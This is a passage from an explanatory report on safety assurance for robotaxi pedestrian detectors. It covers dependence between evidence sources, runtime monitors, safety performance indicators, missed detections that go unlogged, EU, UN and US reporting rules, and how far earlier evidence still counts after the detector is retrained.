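The strength of alternative evidence depends on whether the pieces can be wrong for the same reason, just as a second sensor adds little protection if it misses the same people as the first. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) warns that developers must take more care to show that two detection algorithms are independent when they share inputs.

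Approval criteria can also share inputs. Waymo computes its criteria from test data on the new version and road data from earlier ones, and draws events for its review of vulnerable road users from all the other criteria. Suppose a robotaxi's detector fails to report a man carrying a mattress, and he steps back in time to avoid being hit. The car does not brake, and its log contains no pedestrian. If the company searches only these logs for near misses, the missed detection will keep the event out of the predicted collision rate, the list of high-severity scenarios, the review of vulnerable road users and the list of escalated issues, making all four look better than they should.

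Dependence between release criteria can greatly reduce the confidence gained from passing them. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that the detector has a dangerous weakness. Each of five criteria has an 80% chance of revealing it and never raises a false alarm. If the criteria are independent and the detector passes all five, the chance of a weakness falls to about 1 in 28,000. If the criteria all depend on the same logs, so that they reveal the weakness together or not at all, the chance falls only to 1 in 46.

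An assessor can look for this by choosing one plausible failure and asking how each source of evidence could overlook it:

| Evidence | Why it might not reveal the missed man |
|---|---|
| Replayed driving logs | The detector left him out of the log |
| Simulation | The simulator gives the planner his position directly, or its images are easier than real ones |
| Labelled road images | They include nobody like him, or the labeller overlooked him too |
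| Staged track tests | Nobody thought of testing a man with a mattress |
| Injury reports | He stepped back, or the fleet has not driven far enough |

Combined evidence is strongest when the reasons in the right-hand column differ. Aurora takes most of its perception tests from labelled recordings of real roads. These can include situations no engineer imagined, but the tests depend on correct labels. Aurora also uses test tracks to collect data on people lying in the road, which its trucks had not encountered on public roads. On a track, engineers know exactly where the person is, so they will notice if the system fails to detect them, but they can stage only situations they have thought of. The two sources compensate for each other's weaknesses much better than two analyses of the same logs would.

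Waymo's 2023 account by Favarò and colleagues classifies each method of assessing driving behaviour along five dimensions: how severe the harm could be, whether the car or someone else starts the conflict, which driving ability the method tests, whether the car is working normally, and whether the method assesses single events or overall rates. The collision avoidance tests, for example, cover only conflicts that others start while the car is working normally. Developers could use the classification to find combinations that need another method. But the dimensions don't include the source of the data, so two methods can cover different combinations and still depend on the same detector having noticed a pedestrian.

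## What can monitoring after deployment show, and what does it miss?

Once the robotaxis carry passengers, the company can monitor them in two ways. An onboard runtime monitor checks inputs or outputs during a drive and can trigger a safe response, such as slowing down or pulling over, so it may protect a pedestrian in front of the car. Field monitoring collects and analyzes data from the whole fleet to check the safety case. It is too slow to protect that pedestrian, but it can show that the company misjudged how often such encounters go wrong.

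### Runtime monitors

Many runtime monitors look for unfamiliar inputs, because a network is usually less reliable on images unlike its training data. A common design has three steps:

1. After training, engineers run the training images through the network and record its internal responses, which are long lists of numbers summarising each image.
2. On the road, the monitor calculates how far the response to the current image lies from the recorded ones.
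3. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the monitor treats the image as unfamiliar and triggers the safe response.

A simpler design relies on the network's confidence score, but networks often give high scores to images unlike their training data. The safety cage in SMIRK, the simulated braking system, uses a second network trained to compress and reconstruct its training images. This network reconstructs unfamiliar images badly, so a large reconstruction error serves as the warning.

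In SMIRK's tests, the safety cage failed to reject about 7% of the detector's false detections and wrongly rejected about 3% of its correct detections within 50 metres. The cage checks only objects that the detector has reported, so it cannot protect a pedestrian the detector has missed.

To catch a missed pedestrian, the monitor would have to assess the whole image, and a distant person fills only a small part of it. It would also have to raise very few false alarms. A robotaxi that averages 20 mph and processes ten images a second processes 1,800 images per mile. If the monitor wrongly flags one in 1,000, it raises nearly two false alarms a mile. Keeping unnecessary stops down to one per 1,000 miles would require a false alarm rate of one in 1.8 million images, and a monitor set to flag so rarely would miss many unfamiliar images. The company could require five flagged images in a row,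 but that takes half a second, during which a car at 35 mph travels 26 feet.

A monitor that flags unfamiliar images can also miss the detector's errors and react to correct outputs, because the detector may be right about an unfamiliar image and wrong about a familiar one. For example, the monitor would stop the car for a person in a strange costume even if the detector had correctly reported them, but would do nothing if the detector missed someone in a dark coat on an ordinary evening.

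Other runtime monitors check whether the car is still inside its ODD. In *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2026) use the example of automated trucks that must not drive in heavy snow. The argument needs three claims: the truck measures the snowfall correctly, it determines from the measurement that it has left its ODD, and it then manoeuvres to a safe stop. The first claim again depends on perception, so field monitoring has to include checking how often the truck fails to recognise heavy snow.

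### Safety performance indicators

A safety performance indicator (SPI) is a measured quantity with a threshold, tied to a claim in the safety case. The term comes from UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products that UL first published in 2020. According to *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024), developers generally collect evidence before an assessment to support a claim, whereas an SPI detects situations in which the claim might be false. Koopman, who helped to write UL 4600, also insists that an SPI must be linked to a claim. For example, a company may want to know how long its passengers wait for a car, but this measure is not an SPI because no waiting time would show that the safety case is wrong.

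Lagging SPIs measure harm or near-harm directly, such as crashes and near misses. Leading SPIs measure things that tend to come earlier, such as sensor faults and perception failures. The robotaxi company might use these three:

| Claim | SPI | Threshold | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed detections cause at most one serious pedestrian injury per 100 million miles | Serious pedestrian injuries after a missed detection | Three in a calendar year | Lagging |
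| The detector misses at most 1 in 1,000 critical encounters | Critical misses found by any method | 20 in a quarter | Leading |
| The car recognises heavy snow, which is outside its ODD, and comes to a safe stop | Share of driving time during heavy snow, according to weather stations, in which cars kept going | 1% | Leading |

The thresholds have to allow for chance. A fleet exactly at the permitted rate would average 12.5 critical misses a quarter and would reach the threshold of 20 in about 3% of quarters, or once in eight years. A fleet at twice the permitted rate would average 25 and have an 87% chance of reaching the threshold in any quarter. The injury SPI is much less sensitive. Even at twice the permitted rate, the fleet has only an 8% chance of reaching three serious injuries in a year.

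Wagner and Carlan write that a system should satisfy all its SPIs when it enters service, but that confidence in them is low at that point because there is so little data. They add that developers can trust a leading SPI to predict harm only after comparing its predictions with what happens. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission presented such a comparison to the UN group on automated driving in October 2026, using recordings that contained 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving fairly well. Given one crash and one stretch of normal driving, it would rank the crash as more dangerous about 88% of the time, compared with about 83% for the time left before a collision at current speeds.

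The recordings come from SHRP2, an American study of human drivers in cars fitted with instruments. A robotaxi can calculate these distances and times only for objects it has detected. If it misses a pedestrian, both indicators would be calculated as if the pedestrian were not there.

### From a violation to a revised argument

The idea of revising a safety case during operation predates robotaxis. Tim Kelly, an early developer of structured safety arguments, called it "safety case maintenance". Later proposals for *dynamic safety cases* connect claims to operating data, so new data can raise or lower confidence in each claim. Wagner and Carlan describe a similar "live" safety case, in which software checks claims against the latest evidence and identifies which parts of the argument a system change affects.

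Loba, Graubohm and colleagues divide the life of a safety argument into three phases. Developers start from a general template, adapt it to their system until it is ready for release, and then maintain it in service. An SPI violation leads to an analysis of the root cause, which can have three kinds of result:

- The developer recalibrates an assumption or a threshold and leaves the structure of the argument alone.
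- The developer changes the structure, for example by adding a claim or narrowing the ODD.
- The developer also corrects the template, because later projects would inherit the same gap.

In the robotaxi example, suppose reviewers find 24 critical misses between January and March, four above the threshold. Thirteen of them happened on two evenings of heavy snow, when the cars should not have been driving. Weather records show that cars kept going for 30% of the driving time during heavy snow, which also violates the third SPI. The company suspends service whenever snow is forecast while engineers look for the cause. Wagner and Carlan mention grounding the whole fleet as a possible response at this stage.

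The engineers discover that the snow monitor learned mostly from daytime images and mistakes snow under street lamps for rain. They could argue for recalibration. That would be right if, for example, the SPI was a poor measure because the weather station stood on a hill where far more snow falls than in the streets. Loba, Graubohm and colleagues expect various violations early in commercial operation, not all of which will require a new argument. But a developer can also recalibrate a threshold just to make a violation disappear. The threshold of 20 critical misses follows from the injury limit, so the company cannot raise it without evidence that critical encounters are rarer, or the other safeguards better, than it assumed.

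Here the weather station is accurate and claim 4 of the original argument, that the car recognises when it is leaving its design conditions and stops safely, is false. The company replaces it with three narrower claims:

- Claim 4a: Staff suspend the service before forecast heavy snow reaches the city. Evidence: past forecasts compared with recorded snowfall.
- Claim 4b: If heavy snow arrives without a forecast, the car recognises it by day and by night. Evidence: tests of a retrained monitor on night-time snow.
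- Claim 4c: A car that recognises heavy snow comes to a safe stop. Evidence: the share of attempted stops that succeeded, from driving logs.

Claim 4c matches a gap that Loba, Graubohm and colleagues include in their example. Their template covered recognising that the truck had left its ODD but not whether the truck would then stop, and they treat this omission as a reason to correct the template. Claim 4b depends on a retrained monitor, so the company must decide how much of its earlier evidence still applies to the changed software.

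Under the life cycle, the argument should never be invalid while the system is in service. An SPI cannot guarantee this. The robotaxis drove through two snowy evenings while the argument relied on a false claim. The company found out afterwards, and only because weather stations recorded the snow and reviewers found the missed pedestrians.

### Misses that nobody logs

If the detector misses a pedestrian who then steps back in time, the car's log may contain no trace of the miss. Safety performance indicators (SPIs) built on the car's own object list are therefore least reliable for missed detections, the failure that matters most here. The company has several ways to find these misses, but each leaves some undetected.

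If the lidar detects a person-sized object where the camera network reports nothing, the car can save the data for review. This works only if the two sensors produce separate results and do not miss the same people. Some newer systems use a single model for the whole driving task, from sensor data to decisions, and may not produce an object list that engineers could compare with the lidar. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's delegation told the UN group in October 2026 that such systems offer limited visibility into their decisions and make root causes hard to analyse.

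When a car detects a pedestrian, software can automatically search the car's earlier images for the same person. It may find that someone first detected at 15 metres was already visible at 40. This method finds late detections, but not people the car never detects, such as a man who walks behind a parked van before the network responds to him. The worst failures are therefore the most likely to stay hidden, and a company that relied on this method would conclude that its detector responds late when it sometimes doesn't respond at all.

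In offline relabelling, a larger model in a data centre processes the cars' recordings. It has more than a fraction of a second to produce an answer, and can use images from after the event as well as before. But if both models were trained on the same labelled images, they may miss the same people. Choosing which recordings to process is just as hard. A fleet produces too much data to upload everything, so the cars usually send recordings that meet some trigger, such as hard braking. A car that fails to detect a pedestrian does not brake for them, so that trigger would not capture the failure.

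The company could avoid that bias by uploading a random 1% of its driving, which is 500,000 miles or 25,000 hours a year. This sample would contain about 500 critical encounters. It would include an average of 0.5 critical misses a year at the permitted miss rate, and one a year at twice that rate. Even with a flawless offline model, counting these misses would be no more informative than counting serious injuries.

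Pedestrians, passengers, police officers and other drivers can report what the car did not notice, as a school district did when robotaxis passed its stopped buses. *In use monitoring of AVs Road Incident Taxonomy*, from the British transport research organisation TRL, notes that data from the automated system may not explain how and why an incident happened, and suggests using footage from street cameras, smartphones and dashcams. These sources do not share the detector's weaknesses, but they depend on somebody being there, recognising the danger and knowing whom to tell, so the company will seldom learn of a near miss on an empty street at night. The reports also do not count the encounters that went well, so they can prove that a failure exists but cannot show how common it is.

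### How long a doubled risk takes to show

Suppose the fleet's true injury rate is twice the limit because its detector misses pedestrians twice as often as allowed. The fleet then causes one serious injury a year on average instead of the allowed 0.5. A single injury in the first year is weak evidence that the rate is above the limit, since a fleet exactly at the limit has a 39% chance of at least one.

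Critical misses are much more frequent, so the company can use them to find out sooner, if it detects them. The table gives the time needed for a 50% and an 87% chance of a warning. Each threshold gives a fleet exactly at the limit about a 3% chance of a false alarm.

| What the company counts | Expected per year at the limit | Expected per year at twice the limit | Time for an even chance of a warning | Time for an 87% chance |
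|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injuries | 0.5 | 1 | 10 years | 25 years |
| Critical misses, all seen | 50 | 100 | 5 weeks | 3 months |
| Critical misses, one in ten seen | 5 | 10 | 1 year | 2½ years |

If the company sees every miss, it can detect the problem within months. If it sees only one miss in ten, it has to distinguish ten observed misses a year from five, and it needs about a year to have an even chance of doing so. If misses cluster, for example on one foggy night, the company needs longer to be sure.

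The last row also assumes that the company knows it sees only one miss in ten. If it believes it sees them all, it will compare ten recorded misses with an allowance of 50 and conclude that the detector is five times better than required, when the detector actually misses twice as many objects as permitted. More driving will not correct this mistake. The company must estimate what share of misses its methods find before it can use a low count to support the safety case.

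One way to estimate the total number of critical misses comes from ecology, where researchers estimate the size of an animal population by marking the animals they catch and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Suppose the lidar comparison finds 20 critical misses in a year and offline relabelling finds 25, with five on both lists. The lidar comparison found a fifth of the misses that relabelling found. If it also found a fifth of all misses, the total is 100.

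This calculation underestimates the number of misses if the two methods overlook the same people. Suppose 50 of the 100 misses involve pedestrians whom neither method can find. Each method finds 20 of the other 50, and eight appear on both lists. The estimate is 20 × 20 / 8, or 50, which equals the annual allowance. The company would report that the detector complies, although it misses twice as many people as permitted.

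Staged encounters can test the monitoring methods. Staff can place a dummy beside a closed road at a recorded time, drive a car past it, and see whether the monitoring finds the cases where the perception system missed the dummy. Like other track tests, staged encounters cover only situations that somebody has thought of.

### What the law requires

The rules for automated vehicles require companies to report harm more clearly than they require them to look for misses.

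In the EU, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets three deadlines for manufacturers of fully automated vehicles:

- They must notify the authorities of critical occurrences without delay.
- They must report some events within one month if these need a remedy, including driving outside the ODD and failing to reach a safe stop.
- They must submit a yearly report, with events expressed per hour or per kilometre of automated driving.

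A critical occurrence requires a collision that causes an injury needing medical assistance, damage above a threshold, or an airbag deployment. The robotaxi fleet at twice its limit would have 100 critical misses a year, but only about one serious injury that required immediate notice. The regulation's list of reportable events has no separate entry for missed detections. Its wider category of non-critical occurrences includes emergency manoeuvres to avoid a collision, but a car that overlooks a pedestrian does not make one.

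The yearly report comes closer to testing the safety case. The manufacturer has to demonstrate that performance in service is consistent with the assessment made before the vehicle went on sale, and that it has dealt with significant new problems. It must also report newly identified scenarios relevant to safety. If a detector missed 2 in 1,000 critical encounters instead of 1, the manufacturer would have to disclose the difference, but only if it had found the misses. The list limits critical occurrences to those "known to the manufacturer". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the rules in March 2026, mainly for automated parking, but did not change the reporting duties.

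Under the UN instruments, manufacturers would report both critical and "significant" occurrences, according to Connected Automated Driving. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), an American industry association, objected to the draft thresholds, which included medical attention and towing. It argued that someone who buys a bandage at a pharmacy might count as injured, and that a minor collision can damage a sensor and leave an automated car undrivable. Both objections are fair for judging a single event, but minor events are more frequent than serious ones, so excluding them would make a worsening trend harder to see.

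Several governments are trying to improve the UN texts. GlobalAutoRegs reports that Britain called the definition of a critical occurrence logically inconsistent at the October 2026 meeting. The European Commission proposed adding leading SPIs and explicit steps from monitoring results to corrective action and a review of the approval. Another proposal, for the draft guidance in the GlobalAutoRegs collection, would remove reduced safety margins from the list of signs of an unreasonable risk, although a fleet could show reduced margins before anyone was hurt. The guidance could be adopted in March 2027 at the earliest.

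In the United States, companies report crashes under a standing order that the federal regulator, NHTSA, issued in 2021 and last amended in 2025. Before the order, NHTSA received few timely notifications, and they were inconsistent across manufacturers. Under the current version, companies must report the most serious crashes within five days of learning of them. The order has given the public far more data on automated vehicles, but it does not cover near misses.

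A manufacturer that sets its own thresholds can relax one after violating it. TRL's *In use monitoring of AVs Outcome reporting* proposes a process that would prevent this. Manufacturers would calculate the SPIs, but the regulator and the approval authority would develop the targets and thresholds and would only consult the manufacturer. The regulator would also collect the data on conventional driving for comparison, but it would still depend on the manufacturer's count of events.

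The reporting duty is broader in aviation, where EU law requires pilots, engineers and others to report specified events that could endanger an aircraft if nobody corrects the cause, even when no one is hurt. In its machine learning guidance, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks developers to decide which data to record in service, set target values and thresholds, and use the data to check whether their design assumptions still hold. Pilots and air traffic controllers can also notice errors that an aircraft's own software does not record, but an empty robotaxi has no one on board to do this.

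## When the model is updated, how much of the old evidence still counts?

After the two snowy evenings, the robotaxi company retrained the monitor that recognises heavy snow at night. Suppose the company also retrains the pedestrian detector, adding several thousand images of people in snow. The new detector will be on the road, but almost all the test results and driving records in the safety case come from the old one.

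### Why retraining can change any output

When a programmer patches ordinary code, reviewers can read the change and trace which other parts of the program use it. If the patch alters only how the car calculates its distance from the kerb, they can concentrate on the functions that use that distance. Reviewers can't trace a change to a neural network this way. Its outputs depend on millions of shared weights, and retraining may alter nearly all of them, so adding images of people in snow to the training data could change how the network responds to a cyclist in sunshine.

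Training does not prevent this, because it minimises the average error over the training images. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) points out that this objective does not constrain the model's output on any particular input. Many sets of weights give almost the same average error but produce mistakes on different images.

Retraining also undermines evidence about other parts of the car. A runtime monitor that compares the network's internal responses with recorded ones needs new recordings, because the same image now produces different responses. According to the company, other safeguards prevent injury after 99% of critical misses, but that figure applies to the people the old detector missed. If the new detector misses different people, the radar may be worse at finding them.

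### Fewer misses, but new ones

A regression is a case that the old version handled correctly and the new version gets wrong. Suppose the company replays recordings of 100,000 critical encounters through both detectors:

| | New detector finds the pedestrian | New detector misses the pedestrian | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old detector finds the pedestrian | 99,870 | 30 | 99,900 |
| Old detector misses the pedestrian | 60 | 40 | 100 |
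| Total | 99,930 | 70 | 100,000 |

The new detector misses 30% fewer pedestrians than the old one, but it misses 30 whom the old one found. Researchers call these cases negative flips. The negative flip rate is their share of all cases, here 0.03%.

Such an update can increase injuries, as in the earlier comparison of detectors A and B. Over the 100 million miles that the recordings represent, the old detector would cause one injury if all the old misses happened in ordinary conditions. The new detector would cause about three if five of the 30 new misses happen at night in heavy rain, where half of all misses injure someone.

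Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, measured negative flips in networks that sort photographs into categories:

| Change | Error rate before | Error rate after | Negative flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train the same network again | 30.2% | 30.3% | 6.4% |
| Double the training images per category | 28.6% | 23.7% | 4.0% |
| Use a larger network | 30.2% | 25.9% | 4.9% |
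| Increase the categories from 500 to 1,000 | 19.3% | 23.7% | 8.1% |

The larger network corrected the old model's errors on about 9.3% of the images and introduced new errors, called negative flips, on 4.9%. Starting training from the old model's weights did not eliminate negative flips either.

These percentages do not transfer directly to a pedestrian detector, which makes far fewer errors, so a relative measure is more useful. When Yan and colleagues retrained a network, the new version had about 30% as many negative flips as it would have if the two versions' errors were independent. If the robotaxi detector behaved the same way, retraining that left the total at 100 misses would still replace about 30 of them with new ones.

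One remedy, focal distillation, penalises the new model for departing from the old model's outputs, most heavily on images that the old model got right. It cut the negative flip rate for the retrained network from 6.4% to 2.4%, while the error rate rose slightly. It helped much less when the number of categories doubled, and the best version still had a negative flip rate of 7.1%. Combining 16 networks into one model reduced the rate to 1.7%, but running 16 networks takes much more computation. The models' estimated uncertainty was often higher on images that the old model got right and the new model got wrong, but not distinctly enough to identify them.

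Later work, *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training*, extends the idea to robustness, which an update can also lose on individual inputs. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes a training method that starts from a cap on the negative flip rate, at zero or a chosen constant, and relaxes it into a penalty in the training objective. The paper notes that researchers also use the rate to measure regressions in language models. The penalty is useful, but it doesn't guarantee that the updated model will avoid regressions on pedestrians who were not in the training images, so the company still has to count regressions on fresh data.

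### Starting again every month

Suppose the company releases a new version every month, and each version drives about 4.2 million miles before it is replaced. If none of the earlier evidence counts, a month without a serious injury gives a 95% upper bound on the serious-injury rate of 3 per 4.2 million miles, or 72 per 100 million, which is 72 times the target. A version would need six years in service to support the claim from its own record.

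Critical misses provide evidence faster, as before. The fleet has about 4,200 critical encounters a month, and a month without a miss would put the bound at about 1 in 1,400, below the allowance of 1 in 1,000. But even a detector with half the permitted miss rate has only a 12% chance of a month without a miss. Also, no version is in use for a full year of weather; the June version, for example, is replaced before the freezing fog of January.

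After a small change to the model, the old record is still relevant, but it is hard to decide how much weight to give it. Under the functional safety standard IEC 61508, none of it would count. According to Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, the standard accepts experience from past use only if it concerns an identical system in identical conditions. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots and other physical AI systems, likewise warns against presuming that evidence for one configuration remains valid after a material change. Salako and colleagues think it reasonable to object that the standard's rule is too severe, since small changes can greatly reduce reliability but rarely do.

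It is a mistake to add up the miles of every version as if a single version had driven them all. If 72 monthly versions drive 300 million miles without a serious injury, the result puts an upper limit on their average serious-injury rate. The latest version drove only 4.2 million of those miles and could be much worse than the average.

### What a belief in improvement is worth

Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, worked out what an assessor can conclude from a belief that the new system is no worse than the old one. Call the assessor's confidence in that belief c. If the old system is known to fail with probability p, the expected failure probability of the new one is at most

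(1 − c) + c × p

This bound assumes the worst in both cases. If the belief is right, the new system is only as good as the old one, and if it is wrong, the new system fails every time. With 90% confidence in the belief and an old failure rate of 1 in 1,000, the bound on the new failure rate is about 10%, so the belief alone gives very little support for the new system's safety.

Tests of the new system soon rule out the extreme case. In one example, the assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails at most once in 1,000 trials, and 90% sure that the new one is no worse. The last column shows how long the robotaxi fleet would need if each trial were a critical encounter:

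| Trials of the new system, all without failure | Highest expected failure probability | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | None |
| 10 | 0.51% | 2 hours |
| 1,000 | 0.104% | 1 week |
| 10,000 | 0.100% | 10 weeks |

The figure never falls below 0.1%, however long the tests continue, because the assessor's beliefs allow that the old system only just met its limit and that the new one is exactly as good. To get below 0.1%, the assessor needs evidence that the old system might be much better than its limit, or even perfect. *Using Pre Change Operational Evidence For Predicting Post Change Reliability* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou and Strigini, 2024) also starts from some prior confidence that a system is free of faults. That confidence could be reasonable for simple shutdown software in a nuclear plant, but not for a detector that is known to miss people.

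The figures in the table are also averages, not 95% bounds, and they apply only if there are no misses. A detector with a true miss rate of exactly one pedestrian in 1,000 has only a 37% chance of completing 1,000 encounters without a miss.

Littlewood and colleagues prove that it is optimistic to use the assessor's beliefs about the old system's failure rate as the prior for the new one and update it with the new test results, even if the new system is certain to be no worse. In one of their examples, this method gives an expected failure rate of about 1 in 112,000 after 100,000 trials without failure, while the worst case consistent with the same beliefs is about 1 in 38,000.

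Clean tests provide less reassurance about a system that someone has partly repaired, because an improvement can turn a bad system into a mediocre one. A bad system would probably fail during the tests, but a mediocre one may pass them all.

### When a good record stops helping

The exact form of the belief in improvement also matters. Salako and colleagues analyse a case with the same limit and engineering goal as the earlier robotaxi calculation. The assessor has 90% prior confidence that each version meets the goal and is 95% sure that the new version is no worse than the old.

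The old version's record helps most when it contains about 460 to 530 million event-free miles, depending on the other assumptions. Beyond that, more event-free miles on the old version *reduce* confidence in the new one. A 95% belief in improvement leaves a 5% chance that the new version is worse, but doesn't specify the circumstances in which it would be. The cautious assumption is that it is worse if the old version was exceptionally good. A very long clean record suggests that the old version was exceptionally good, which makes it more likely that the new version is worse.

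*Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) removes this effect with a stronger condition, called unconditional improvement. The new version must have probability φ of being no worse than the old one, whatever the old one's true failure rate. If the old version has a long enough clean record, the earlier formula for conservative Bayesian inference, with φ in place of θ, gives the least confidence the assessor can have in the new version. Before the new version has driven any miles, that confidence equals φ. If φ is 90%, a month without a serious injury raises the confidence only to 90.4%. To have 95% confidence in every monthly release from the first day, the company has to be 95% sure each time that the update didn't make the system worse.

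Some changes can justify a high φ. If engineers add an independent monitor that can stop the car safely, the new car should fail only in situations where the old one also failed. This is not true of the retrained detector, because its 30 regressions are failures the old one did not have. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues also note that a change made to improve performance does not necessarily improve safety. For example, retraining the detector to reduce ghost braking might make it miss more pedestrians.

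For retraining, the company could try to base φ on its past updates. By the rule of three, 60 updates without a harmful one would put an upper bound of 5% on the share of harmful updates, but at one update a month, collecting that record would take five years. Establishing that an update was harmless is also hard. In one month, a detector at the permitted miss rate would have about four critical misses, while one at twice that rate would have about eight, and chance can easily hide a difference that small.

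With monthly releases, the old version also has only a month's record, but the result assumes a long one. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues leave the problem of combining experience across many changes to future work. Until someone solves it, a company that updates less often can make more use of these results, but it will also leave known faults on the road for longer.

A falling trend in how often human drivers take over across versions cannot replace evidence about the updated model. In their 2020 study of operational testing, Zhao and colleagues explain why extrapolating that trend is unsuitable for safety claims.

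### Impact analysis and regression suites

In change impact analysis, engineers trace which claims and evidence depend on the part they have changed. The method assumes they know all the connections. For the retrained snow monitor, the record of past snow forecasts (claim 4a) still counts, and so do the logs of safe stops (claim 4c), as long as the software that carries out the stop is unchanged. Snow recognition at night (claim 4b) needs new tests, and so does the pedestrian detector if it shares part of a network with the monitor.

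When the model is updated, impact analysis can preserve evidence about brakes, sensors and procedures. It fails for the network itself, because engineers cannot predict which pedestrians a change will cause it to detect differently. The cautious course is to treat all earlier evidence about the network's outputs as evidence about a different component.

A regression suite is a fixed set of tests that every new version must pass. It can show that a known fault, such as late detection of people against low sun, has stayed fixed. To use it as evidence about pedestrians in general, the company has to assume that the suite represents them. If an update causes new failures in 30 of every 100,000 encounters, a suite of 3,000 randomly chosen encounters has a 41% chance of containing none of those failures.

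The assumption also becomes less true as the tests are reused. According to *Re-estimation of software reliability after maintenance*, regression tests can't be reused to estimate the reliability of changed software, because developers' changes depend on earlier test results. In the robotaxi example, engineers would collect images similar to those in which the detector missed pedestrians, then retrain it. Its results on those tests would improve more than its performance on the street.

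Reusing a test suite to choose between models can weaken its evidence, even if nobody looks at the individual failures. Suppose engineers train 20 candidate detectors, each of which misses exactly one pedestrian in 1,000. Each has a 5% chance of passing 3,000 encounters without a miss. If their results are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one of the 20 passes. If a company releases that candidate, its clean test does not show with 95% confidence that it meets the allowance. Candidates trained on similar data will tend to miss the same people, which lowers the 64%, but selecting the best result still biases the evidence in that candidate's favor.

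The remedy is to keep a sealed test set, use it once for the version the company intends to release, and then replace it. The fleet takes 22 days to collect 3,000 critical encounters, so it could supply a fresh set for each monthly release, but people would have only about a week to label the recordings.

### Running the new model beside the old

In silent running, often called shadow mode, the new detector processes live images in the cars while the old one remains in control. The company can compare their outputs on real streets without exposing anyone to the new detector's mistakes. It can also make the same comparison on past encounters by replaying recordings.

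*Re-estimation of software reliability after maintenance* proposes an economical way to use such comparisons. Engineers update the old version's reliability estimate by measuring how the two versions differ:

new miss rate = old miss rate + regressions per encounter − repairs per encounter

In the 100,000 replayed encounters, this gives (100 + 30 − 60)/100,000, or 70 misses per 100,000. Reviewers need to examine only the 90 encounters in which one detector found the pedestrian and the other did not.

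The method assumes that the old estimate is right. The 40 pedestrians whom both detectors miss cause no disagreement, so nobody will discover them this way. If the old detector missed another 100 people without the company noticing, and the new one misses them too, both estimates are too low by 100. The comparison therefore measures the change in risk much better than the risk itself.

Silent running also needs many encounters. A month of it on all 1,000 cars would produce an average of 1.25 regressions and 2.5 repairs, with a 29% chance of no regressions. Even if the new detector is as good as it appeared in the replay, the company would need more than six months of silent running for an even chance of statistically convincing evidence that it is better. A company with monthly releases would have replaced that detector several times by then. Stored recordings can supply more encounters if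 the company chose them without relying on the old detector to notice the pedestrian.

Silent running cannot show what happens once the new detector affects the driving. If the detector reports a pedestrian who isn't there during silent running, the car does not brake, so nobody finds out whether the car behind would have stopped in time. Engineers have to test these consequences in simulation or on a track, and then in a limited release.

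### Phased release and rollback

Putting a new version on a few cars first, as Waymo's approvals allow, limits the harm if the other evidence was wrong. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) describes work by Bishop and colleagues on this "confidence bootstrapping", in which safe operation at one stage supports a larger deployment at the next. They argue that bootstrapping is inevitable because any claim about a new system has a non-negligible chance of being wrong. They offer a conservative Bayesian method for limiting the risk at each stage.

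Phased release works only if a problem appears, and staff notice it, while few cars are exposed. It does not work for seasonal faults or for misses that nobody logs. Frequent updates also leave little time for a phased release. The earlier example, a release limited to 200 cars for five weeks, would still be running when the next monthly version was due.

Rollback means reinstalling the old version when the new one proves worse. There is a strong case for reusing the old evidence after a rollback, because the company is again running the system it tested, but only if nothing else has changed. If the company has since altered the cameras, the maps or the planning software, nobody has tested the old detector with the changed parts. Rollback also brings back the 60 misses that the update had fixed. If the company retrained the detector because it failed to see people in snow, it may also have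 to suspend service in snow.

### What authorities ask of an update

UN Regulation 156, in force since January 2021, covers software updates to road vehicles in countries that apply it. A manufacturer must hold a certificate for its software update management system, the processes it uses to identify, assess, document and deliver updates. The certificate lasts up to three years. For each update, the manufacturer has to check compatibility with the target vehicles and assess whether the change affects any approved system or anything else needed for safe operation. If the update affects the vehicle's type approval, the manufacturer has to go back to the approval authority.

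For over-the-air updates, the regulation requires that a vehicle can return to the previous version or enter a safe state if installation fails or is interrupted. This requirement does not cover a detector that installs correctly but misses 30 pedestrians the previous version detected. The regulation does not specify how many such regressions are permitted, and the manufacturer has to find them in its assessment.

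ISO/PAS 8800 leaves the detailed safety argument to each project, so a developer who retrains a model also has to justify how much of the earlier evidence they reuse.

Other industries often compare the new system with the old one, as French railways do under GAMAB. Littlewood and colleagues also describe the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) simplified 510(k) route, which requires the maker to show that a new medical device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. An assessor who accepts such a comparison relies on a belief that the new system is no worse, and Littlewood and colleagues knew of no one who had expressed that belief as a number.

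The FDA now also accepts predetermined change control plans, which Congress wrote into law in December 2022. A manufacturer submits the plan with its device, and once the FDA has authorised both, it can make the changes in the plan without a new submission for each. The FDA's guidance for devices that use AI recommends three parts:

- A description of the planned modifications.
- A protocol for developing, testing and introducing them, including how the manufacturer will manage data, retrain the model and decide whether a new version passes.
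- An assessment of the benefits and risks of the modifications, and of how the manufacturer will control those risks.

An early example is Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff capture ultrasound images of the heart. The FDA authorised it in February 2020 and later highlighted its manufacturer's use of such a plan for future modifications. A poor update to this software is easier to catch than one to a robotaxi, because a person holds the probe and a clinician can reject a bad image.

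### Approving a change or approving a plan

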